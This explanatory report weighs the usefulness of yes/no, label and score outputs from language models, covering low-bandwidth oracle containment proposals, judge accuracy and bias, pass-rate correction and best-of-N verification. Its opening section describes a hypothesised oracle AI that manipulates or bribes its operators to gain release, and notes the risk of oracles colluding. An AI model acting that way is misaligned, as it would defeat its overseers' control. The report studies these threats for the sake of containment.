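# Yes/No and Scored AI Outputs: What Present Practice Shows about Their Value

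## What yes/no and scored outputs are, and why their value matters

A classifier-style output is a very short answer in a fixed form: yes or no, a label from a set list, a number on a scale, or a choice among options the model is given. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write essays and working programs, but companies and researchers also use them in great volume for these short answers, to grade a text, pick the better of two drafts or block a harmful request. The value of these answers matters to the people who build such systems for reasons of engineering and cost. It also matters in AI safety, because one proposal for handling a powerful AI that nobody fully trusts is to let it answer only in this form.

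The proposal belongs to a family of designs that researchers call oracles. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle AI as one that does nothing in the world except answer questions. A sufficiently skilled oracle could still use its answers to trick or bribe its operators into giving it more control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) modelled a worst case in which at least one of the oracle's many possible outputs leads to its release, and release brings it more reward than any honest answer could, so it always chooses release. The paper's remedy is to make the dangerous output unavailable. A low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a short list of answers that its designers fixed in advance and judged safe; in the extreme case, the list is just yes and no. Designers who want more general answers could estimate the length of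 the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones.

In one of their examples, the oracle names a company from a list on a stock exchange. Its reward ranges from 1 if that company's shares do best over the following week to 0 if they do worst. In another, people fund two research projects from a list, one named by the oracle and one drawn at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The safety argument depends on several conditions, including that the oracle pursues only the reward for its next answer. Toby Ord suggested a stricter variant in which the machine answers only yes or no and its keepers reset it after every answer. Häggström's *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (2018) examines this variant. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the Canadian nonprofit LawZero, describes a related current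 approach. LawZero wants to train a system only to estimate probabilities, and then use its estimates to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

A low-bandwidth oracle is safe because its answers are short, but their shortness also limits its use. A single yes or no cannot convey a proof or a treatment plan, though the oracle can identify which of a thousand proofs is sound if people supply them. The design is therefore worth having only if short answers about work produced elsewhere are quite valuable. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not measure that value (their one experiment concerned a different design). Developers already use models this way every day because short answers are fast and cheap and programs can act on them directly, so their experience is initial evidence about usefulness. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the methods in use mostly assume that the model is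 not trying to mislead anyone.

### Where short answers are already at work

Companies now sell models, or special access to models, just for short answers. OpenAI opened its service, the Decisions API, to all customers in October 2026. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a service for "questions with bounded answers" that runs up to ten times faster than the same model does through the ordinary interface. According to the company's documentation, *Decisions*, the service checks conditions, selects from fixed options and scores text or images against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A developer can put up to 400 questions in one request, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and the software company Datadog uses the service to score the risk of commands that AI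 agents write. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison showed the service a photograph and asked whether it contained any mammals, and the service returned a probability of 0.0. He noted that OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and nothing for the answer.

Most of the evidence comes from older uses. In judging, a developer prompts a language model, the judge, to grade a text or pick the better of two. In selection, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and a verifier, either a program or another model, accepts or rejects each one. Developers of reasoning models rely on pass/fail rewards, where an automatic check marks each attempt at a problem right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to right answers more likely. Where no answer key exists, a reward model can score each text by predicting how much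 people would like it, or a judge can mark each criterion in a rubric. Content filters label requests, replies or training documents as allowed or not.

In all of these, someone or something else does the writing. This report calls that writer the generator and each of its attempts a candidate. If a generator solves 30% of a set of problems at the first attempt, and 50% when a verifier picks among ten attempts, the generator still wrote every correct solution, and the verifier added 20 percentage points. The 50% figure alone would not show how much the verifier added, so the useful experiments also report results without the yes/no or scored outputs.

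In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that gives only choices and yes/no scores, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. When JEV chose every action itself from the valid ones, it completed 42.9% of the tasks. The researchers then trained a small language model (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) on the same kind of task. Rewarding it only for the outcome of each attempt brought it to 72.8%. When JEV also scored whether each action had helped, after seeing the whole attempt, the policy reached 82.9%. JEV's scores thus added about ten points, a useful gain from a model that does the tasks poorly itself. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked JEV whether the task would succeed after each action, the policy reached only 69.3%, which was lower than without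 JEV's scores.

### How much an answer carries

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer from N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, because that is how many such questions it takes to single out one option by halving the list. Picking one option out of 4 conveys 2 bits, and picking one out of 1,024 conveys 10. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles the message from about 10 bits to about 20, while the generator has to do a thousand times as much work. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same arithmetic when they imagine designers who trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. One oracle cannot deliver the answer within that limit, and splitting the question between two oracles raises the problem of collusion.

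When the options are not equally likely, the answer carries less on average, since the receiver could have guessed some of it. For a yes/no answer with probability p of yes, the average is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes/no answer carries an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of "yes" is p = 0.5, 0.72 bits at p = 0.8, and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. A filter that flags one document in a hundred therefore conveys roughly 8 bits per hundred documents. A flag carries 6.6 bits, but each of the ninety-nine "fine" replies carries almost no information.

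If a service answers a yes/no question with a probability to two decimal places, the reply can take 101 values and carry up to 6.7 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a plain yes or no. Limiting the reply to one bit would require rounding the probability to yes or no before it reaches a reader.

### How often the answer is right

Entropy is only a ceiling on what the receiver can learn. A coin toss carries a full bit and is useless as a verdict on a proof. To measure whether verdicts are any good one has to compare them with the truth, and a small table is enough for that. Take 1,000 candidates of which 100 are correct, and a verifier that makes some mistakes in both directions:

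| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 90 of 100, or 0.9. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 90 of 900, or 0.1. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 90 of 180, or 0.5. The base rate is the share of all candidates that are correct, here 100 of 1,000, or 0.1. The same table applies to a content filter, with "target item" in place of "correct" and "flagged" in place of "accepted". The TPR is then the share of target items that the filter flags, and the FPR is the share of harmless items that it flags.

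Half of the candidates the verifier accepts are wrong because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones nine to one. At rates of 0.9 and 0.1, it accepts nine tenths of the correct candidates and a tenth of the wrong ones, which are equal in number. Precision changes with this base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were correct, the same verifier would accept 9 of those and 99 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 8%. With 500 correct, it would rise to 90%. Applying a precision figure from one setting to another therefore requires checking how common correct candidates are in each.

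Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR, does not depend on the base rate. It is 0.8 in the table, 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance, such as a coin flip. J is convenient when a verifier's verdicts are used to train another model, but it hides the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A strict verifier that accepts 80% of correct candidates and no wrong ones has a J of 0.8, as does a lenient verifier that accepts every correct candidate and 20% of the wrong ones. On the thousand candidates above, the strict verifier passes 80, all of them correct, while the lenient one passes 280, of which 180 are wrong. Someone who needs a single reliable answer would want the strict verifier, while someone screening for a rare danger might prefer the lenient one if people can review whatever it flags.

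A verifier's error rates affect how many bits of information its verdict gives about correctness. The verifier in the table accepts 18% of candidates, so its verdict has an entropy of 0.68 bits. Before the verdict, the uncertainty about whether a candidate is correct is 0.47 bits (the entropy at a base rate of 10%). Afterward, an average of 0.26 bits remains. The verdict therefore supplies 0.21 bits about correctness, and the rest of its 0.68 bits is noise.

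### One answer, many answers, and the work behind them

People easily confuse the amount of information in a single answer with the total across all answers. A filter that flags 1% of a billion training documents transmits about 0.08 bits per document, but about 80 million bits, or ten megabytes, in total. A training run with a million pass/fail verdicts can pass up to a million bits to the policy, so large effects from such a run would not show that a single bit is powerful. The difference also matters to anyone who hopes to keep an oracle safe by limiting how much information each answer can carry, because enough small answers can together convey a lot.

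Computation is separate from both. A judge may reason for thousands of words about a long proof and then output "valid", which is one bit at most. Liu and colleagues instead switched off reasoning in one of the general models they tested and read its answer from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word. The two outputs have the same form but take very different amounts of computation. The output is also small only if the reasoning stays hidden, because a person who reads the judge's explanation receives far more than one bit.

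In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) report an experiment whose result is easy to credit to the wrong quantity. A weak model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes/no questions about its own solution. A stronger model from the same family, Claude Opus, answered them, and Haiku revised its attempt. One use they suggest is close to the oracle proposal, though their concern is the theft of a model's weights. The most capable model would send out only yes/no answers, and a weaker one would write the text that users see. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed, Haiku's revised solution was correct in 23% to 72% of cases on the easier test sets and in 7% to 38% on the harder ones. A full Opus answer to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, took about 18,000 bits by their generous count, so ten bits look remarkably few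 for that improvement.

They also ran the procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, and the results suggest that Opus's answers contributed much less than they had appeared to. The 72% comes from only 12 number theory problems, on which Haiku alone recovered 67%. On AIME, Haiku alone did slightly better than it did with Opus's help, 11% against 7%. Opus's answers helped most in geometry, where Haiku recovered 37% with them and 28% alone. Most of the improvement on the easier sets therefore came from the extra computation Haiku spent reviewing its own work, and little came from the ten bits. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which an oracle facing an open problem would not have.

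Increasing the number of questions from ten to a hundred also brought only small and inconsistent gains. Better questions helped more. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, recovery rose from 38% to 52% on a set of short programming tasks, although Haiku then received the text of the questions too, and so more than ten bits of information. When Haiku wrote its own questions on those tasks, it often asked about type hints or unusual inputs while its bug was elsewhere, so accurate answers did not help.

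## Language models as judges of other systems' work

Measuring a judge's error rates requires knowing which candidates are correct. For arithmetic or computer programs, an answer key or a set of tests supplies that knowledge. A hospital discharge summary or a legal analysis has no key, so developers have traditionally paid people to mark such texts. Since about 2023 they have often prompted a language model to do the marking instead. A judge used this way only measures the quality of the generator's work, and its value depends on how closely its verdicts match those of competent people and how much human marking it saves.

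### How a judge is run

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, defines a judge as a function that takes an item and some context and returns a verdict. Most of the context is a prompt that states the task, the criteria and the answer format, and may include a reference answer or a few graded examples. The model replies, sometimes after long hidden reasoning, and an ordinary program extracts the label or number from the reply.

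In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used two prompts to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judge answers to questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. The first prompt contained the question, the fire agency's official answer and a model's answer, and instructed GPT-4o to return only "1" if the model's answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive, or "0" if not. The second instructed it to choose the better of the two answers and reply only "A" or "B".

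The two common formats for using a language model as a judge are single grading and pairwise comparison. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the weaknesses of each. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing 20 systems fully takes 190 pairings. Single grading requires fewer judgments, but the grades can fail to reflect small differences between two answers, and they may shift when the developer replaces the judge with a newer model.

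The two formats can also lead to quite different conclusions about the same system. When Chae and colleagues supplied the relevant legal texts to Exaone 3.5, a small Korean model, the share of its answers that the judge graded correct rose from 14% to 47%, while the share that the judge preferred to the official answer went from 15% to 14%. An answer can be correct without being better than an expert's, so a developer who saw only the comparisons would have missed the improvement in correctness.

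A finer scale does not necessarily yield finer judgments. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a study of question answering across meetings, cites a test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its grades separated only three levels of quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. Three levels carry at most 1.6 bits, about half the maximum for a ten-point scale. Because of this test result, the study limited its own judge to the grades 0, 1 and 2.

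### Agreement with people

Early confidence in language models as judges came largely from Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. That finding concerned general conversation. Researchers have since tested judges in many specialised fields, with less consistent results.

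Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges on medical tasks. Thirteen of these reported how often the judge agreed with experts, with rates from 0.66 to 0.96 and a median of 0.83. Judges agreed with experts more often on narrow questions. Agreement was 0.89 when they checked 13,290 single statements in hospital summaries against patient records, and 0.73 on mental-health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective.

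Such figures depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts split on a yes/no question, because either verdict will match someone.

Raw agreement also flatters a judge when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of summaries are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

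κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One study in the review had a raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59. Across the ten studies that reported kappa, the median was 0.78. However, a good kappa on one set of items may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

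Language model judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other when the question is narrow and the criteria are clear. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) had two models judge whether chatbots had complied with or refused requests, most of them for help with scientific misconduct. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 replies. Agreement with their consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of human annotators.

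The human labels used to validate a judge are sometimes unreliable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether a comment is toxic. When a rater finds both yes and no defensible but must choose one, the label reflects how the rater breaks ties as well as the rater's opinion. A judge that breaks ties differently scores lower as a result. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual validation method, which treats forced choices as the truth, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several acceptable answers.

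Checking a judge also takes some of the human marking that the judge is meant to save. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces that marking by choosing more carefully which items people label. The method looks for a small set on which the judge's agreement with other models is about the same as on the whole collection, and sends only that set to human raters. It needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to estimate how well a judge's scores track human scores.

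### Agreement among judges is not accuracy

Language models that judge other systems' work can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. Their judgments are then reliable, meaning consistent, but not valid, because they don't measure what users want to measure. Developers who lack human labels may still be tempted to trust a judge because other judges agree with it.

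*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found that language models used as judges agreed with one another more than law students did, but that their scores matched the students' only weakly. GPT-5.4 read the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and wrote a legal assessment of each. Three senior law students compared its assessments of 22 cases with the Court's own reasoning and scored the comprehensiveness of each step from 1 to 5. Three model judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did the same. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does but also handles scales and several raters. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek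 and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges follow a pattern common to models rather than human judgment.

The human scores are an unreliable standard, though. The students came within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their alpha was low, partly because nearly all their scores were 4 or 5, which left little variation. Noise in the students' average also limits how well any judge could correlate with it. Taking the alpha of 0.09 at face value, standard psychometric formulas put the reliability of a three-student average at about 0.23, so even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks respectable against that ceiling, but Claude's 0.16 still looks low. The study shows that agreement among the judges was a poor guide to their agreement with the students, but it is much weaker evidence that the judges were wrong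 about the law.

In other results from the same study, agreement depended heavily on the question. Judges and students ranked the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. The judges hardly agreed even with each other on conciseness (alpha 0.08). They matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a required step was present, but the students found the step present in about 98% of cases, so a judge that always answered yes would have done about as well.

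Agreement among judges can still help weed out bad ones. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for choosing judges for an AI dental hygiene coach. The researchers first repair, rerun or flag missing or constant scores. They then drop any judge that, on most criteria, agrees with two commercial models clearly less than those two agree with each other. They propose having expert graders check the accuracy of the remaining judges, but have not yet done this.

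### What sways a verdict besides quality

Zheng and colleagues documented that judges can favour an answer for its position in the prompt, for its length, or because they wrote it themselves. More recent judges still respond to appearances. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave three models pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie, but one answer in each pair also had source labels and other signs of evidence. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the source labels 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

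Source labels alone had one of the strongest effects on this preference, which length alone did not fully explain. In their written reasons, the judges often described the cited answer as better supported or easier to verify. The order of the two answers also influenced verdicts. To deal with this, developers commonly run each comparison twice with the answers swapped, which doubles the cost.

Favouritism toward a judge's own model family was small or absent in recent tests. Meguimtsop and colleagues compared how often two judges counted replies to requests for help with misconduct as refusals, the better behaviour. For replies from OpenAI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 counted refusals 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7. For replies from Anthropic's models, the difference was 0.10 points. DeShong and colleagues found no judge that met their criterion for favouring its own family.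 The judges in these tests applied fixed criteria, which leaves less room for taste than asking which answer is better. Li and colleagues note that even without favouritism, a judge may overlook a related model's errors because both models lack the same knowledge.

One remedy for bias is to tell the judge to ignore citations, length and polish. Zhao and colleagues tried increasingly strict versions of this instruction. The strictest ended the preference for citations, and the judges still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong. But stricter instructions produced ties where there should have been a winner. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs, yet under the stricter prompts the judges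 called many such pairs equal.

A two-step procedure avoided most of this loss. The model first rewrote both answers without their citations while keeping the substance, and then compared the rewritten versions. This recovered the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. The procedure requires a second call, and the first call produces text, so the improvement is not due to the short verdict alone.

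### Why a panel of judges adds little

Language models judging the same work tend to err on the same items, so a panel of them corrects fewer mistakes than a panel of independent judges would. Nine independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 98% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (2026), which found that nine frontier models together carried about as much information as two independent judges. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

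A common formula shows how correlation shrinks a panel. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

By this formula, nine judges are worth two independent votes when r is about 0.44, and a hundred judges would be worth only 2.3. Money for a tenth judge would therefore be better spent on human labels, or on a judge that makes different errors.

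A small, varied panel may still be worthwhile. Li and colleagues observed that panels of judges clustered near the top of the agreement range in healthcare, including a panel of three models from different developers that reached 0.90. Gupta and Joshi also cite a method that models the judges' shared sources of error and beat majority voting on most benchmarks. The evidence on how much more sophisticated aggregation can help is mixed, but none of it supports treating the verdicts of nine judges that agree as nine independent pieces of evidence.

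### Correcting a measured pass rate

Even a judge that makes many mistakes can yield a good estimate of how often a system succeeds, if its error rates are known. A judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so the pass rate that it reports is

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

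The denominator is Youden's J. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Chae and colleagues provide the numbers for an example. Two of them marked a set of GPT-4o's answers on fire safety by hand and compared their marks with the judge's. As percentages of all answers, the results were:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
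|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

Of all the answers, 72.0% were correct and 28.0% were incorrect. The judge accepted 85% of the correct answers (61.2% of the total), a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.85, and 3.2% of the incorrect ones (0.9% of the total), a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.032. It therefore reported a pass rate of 62.1%. The corrected rate is (0.621 − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032) = 0.72, or 72%.

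When GPT-4o judged its own answers, it agreed with people on 88.3% of them but understated the pass rate by ten percentage points, because nearly all its mistakes were rejections of answers that people accepted. It tended to reject answers that contained more detail than a brief official reply, and it also rejected some correct answers that lacked detail. The few wrong answers it accepted were often generic and left out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

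The formula had to return 72% here because the error rates came from the same answers. It is useful for answers that nobody has marked. The judge accepted 44.0% of GPT-4o's answers when a search program had supplied the legal texts, and 59.0% when the researchers had supplied the right ones. If the error rates were the same in both conditions, the true pass rates would be about 50% and 68%, and the benefit of having the right texts would be 18 points rather than 15.

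That condition often fails when the systems differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the wrong answers of stronger generators were harder to detect. A verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If its TPR was 0.9 for both generators, and each was right 60% of the time on its own test, the verifier would pass 67% of the weak generator's answers and 87% of the strong one's. Correcting both pass rates with the error rates measured on the weak generator would give the right figure, 60%, for the weak generator but 95% for the strong one. The correction would therefore widen the strong generator's false lead from 20 points to 35.

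The correction also magnifies random error, since it divides by J. With a J of 0.2, any error in the observed rate becomes five times as large. The judge's error rates are uncertain too, because they come from a limited number of human labels. With 100 labels and plenty of judge verdicts, the corrected rate in the fire-safety example would have a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points. Averaging the 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 4.5 points.

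Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, partly address both problems. They estimate the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. Because a judge is rarely equally good on all inputs, they can also group the answers by the judge's confidence and estimate separate error rates for each group. With this split, mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest competing method, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

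### How many human labels a judge can replace

A developer can collect some human labels for every system under test instead of assuming that a judge's error rates on one system apply to another. The developer averages the judge's verdicts over a large batch of answers, then adds the average difference between the human and judge marks (human minus judge) on a small random sample. If the judge marks a system ten points too low on average, this correction adds back about ten points. Statisticians call this kind of method prediction-powered inference. These methods remove the judge's bias whatever its cause, but they need new human labels each time, so the judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number of labels required.

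Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how far a model judge can reduce the need for human labels. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

It is natural to assume that a judge marks the newest models' answers no more accurately than those models answer the questions. Suppose a judge marks answers to yes/no questions by answering each question itself and checking whether the two answers match. Its mark is right exactly when its own answer is right, so it marks no more accurately than it answers. If the model under test is the best available, the judge will make at least as many marking errors as the model makes mistakes.

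An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, at least 100 of its verdicts are wrong. These errors do the least damage if they are all rejections of correct answers. If they were all acceptances of wrong answers, the judge would be accepting everything, and its verdicts would carry no information. In the best case, the judge accepts 800 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 200, half of them correct. Its verdicts settle the 800, but each of the 200 is still as likely to be right as wrong.

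The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance that remains. A mark that is right or wrong with equal probability has a variance of 0.25, and a fifth of the answers are in that position, so the average remaining variance is 0.05. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The developer therefore still needs 0.05 / 0.09, or 56%, of the labels. In general, if the model gets a share q of the questions wrong, the judge rejects at least 2q of the answers in this best case, and the share of labels still needed is

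(2q × ¼) / (q (1 − q)) = 1 / (2 (1 − q))

This share never falls below one half, though it approaches one half as the model's errors become rare. Dorner and colleagues tested debiasing methods on real evaluations and found that the savings were even smaller.

The limit need not apply to a judge that has an advantage over the model, such as an answer key. The fire-safety judge had the official answers and marked 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers correctly, while GPT-4o answered 72% of the questions correctly. In general, the share of human labels still needed is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. For the fire-safety table this is 43%, so the best possible method would need 43 human labels instead of the 100 needed without a judge. To reduce the labels tenfold on a test where half the answers are correct, a judge that is equally likely to err on correct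 and incorrect answers would have to mark about 97% of the answers correctly.

The calculation also assumes that people label a random sample. In the example with 1,000 questions, a person who checked only the 200 rejected answers would find all 100 mistakes, but to rely on this, people would have to know beforehand that the judge never accepts a wrong answer. When the model being judged is stronger than the judge, this is the hardest thing to know, because the model's remaining mistakes are likely to be ones the judge cannot detect.

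## Choosing the best of many attempts

A judge's verdicts can do more than measure a generator's work. If the generator attempts the same problem several times, a verifier can pick which attempt the user sees. Researchers call this method best-of-N, and it has three steps:

1. The generator writes N candidates. They differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
2. A verifier checks each candidate and either accepts or rejects it, or gives it a score.
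3. A program submits one candidate, either a random one among those accepted or the one with the highest score.

A developer without a verifier can submit the most common answer instead. This majority vote needs nothing beyond the attempts, so a verifier is worth using only if it beats the vote. Voting requires answers that can be compared automatically, such as numbers or option letters. It is of little use for computer programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text.

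Choosing one candidate from N conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 2.3 bits for five candidates and 7 bits for 128. If a share p of attempts is correct, identifying the first correct one takes at most H(p)/p bits on average, however long the list, where H is the binary entropy function. This limit is 4.7 bits when one attempt in ten is correct and 8.1 bits when one in a hundred is.

Terminal-Bench 4 tests AI agents on realistic tasks in a command-line interface. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that counting the best of five attempts instead of a single one raises the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 13.0 percentage points and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.9. The top three models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* are only 3.1 points apart, at 67.2%, 65.2% and 64.1%. Picking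 the right attempt out of five would therefore improve results more than switching between leading models, provided there is a way to recognise the right attempt.

Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. For a single problem that the generator solves with probability p per attempt, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Applying this formula to a test's average p overestimates coverage, because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in attempts from a second model, Google's Gemma-7B, would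 have added 5 percentage points if the two models failed independently, but it added only 1.6 because they mostly fail on the same problems.

### Why wrong acceptances set a ceiling

Coverage is what a perfect verifier would deliver. Iyengar derives what an imperfect one delivers on a problem with solve rate p. Each attempt has a probability a of being both correct and accepted, and a probability s of being accepted at all:

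a = TPR × p

s = a + FPR × (1 − p)

If the attempts are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, which is the verifier's precision on this problem. A random pick from the accepted candidates is therefore also correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

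As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s. Precision is thus a ceiling that no number of attempts can raise.

Suppose the generator solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. Then a is 0.09, s is 0.135, and the ceiling is 67%. With ten attempts, coverage is 65% and success is 51%. With fifty attempts, at least one is almost certain to be correct (coverage is 99.5%), but the program still submits a wrong one about a third of the time (success is 67%).

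The ceiling falls quickly as problems get harder. The table below keeps the TPR at 0.9.

| Solve rate p | Ceiling if FPR is 5% | FPR needed for a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1.8% | 0.01% |

On harder problems, a larger share of candidates are wrong, so the verifier's false positive rate must fall roughly in proportion to the solve rate to keep the same precision. A higher true positive rate would help little, since accepting every correct candidate would raise the ceiling at a solve rate of 0.01 only from 15% to 17%. If the verifier rejects a correct candidate, the generator can write another, but a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts may be submitted.

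Base rates this low already occur in research mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project on problems posed by Paul Erdős, in which 13 of 200 AI-written candidate solutions (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 would pass about 12 of those 13 solutions and about 9 of the other 187.

With only a few attempts, wrongly rejecting correct work matters more. For a single attempt, the formula reduces to TPR × p, so any verifier that sometimes rejects correct work lowers the success rate. Iyengar found that filtering single attempts with a language model reduced the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues for AI agents to fix. The planning method in the same paper chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

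The formula assumes that the program picks at random among accepted candidates. If the program instead submits the candidate with the highest score, the ceiling is the precision among the top scores. This can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted candidates, depending on whether the verifier's most confident verdicts are its most accurate.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested the effect of errors by corrupting a perfect verifier. A one-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of 512 grade-school maths problems. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time, and the majority vote was right 45.5% of the time. A verifier with the answer key reached 77.2%, equal to coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. When Hou flipped 10% of its verdicts at random, success fell to 53.1%, and with 30% flipped it fell to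 28.7%, well below the majority vote. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer reached 21.3%, about the same as choosing at random.

With 10% of verdicts flipped, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.1. At the average solve rate of 20.9%, Iyengar's formula would predict about 70% success. Hou's result was much lower, most likely because many of the problems were far harder than average, and the ceiling drops steeply on such problems. Estimating best-of-N's success from a verifier's average error rates and an average solve rate can therefore overstate it.

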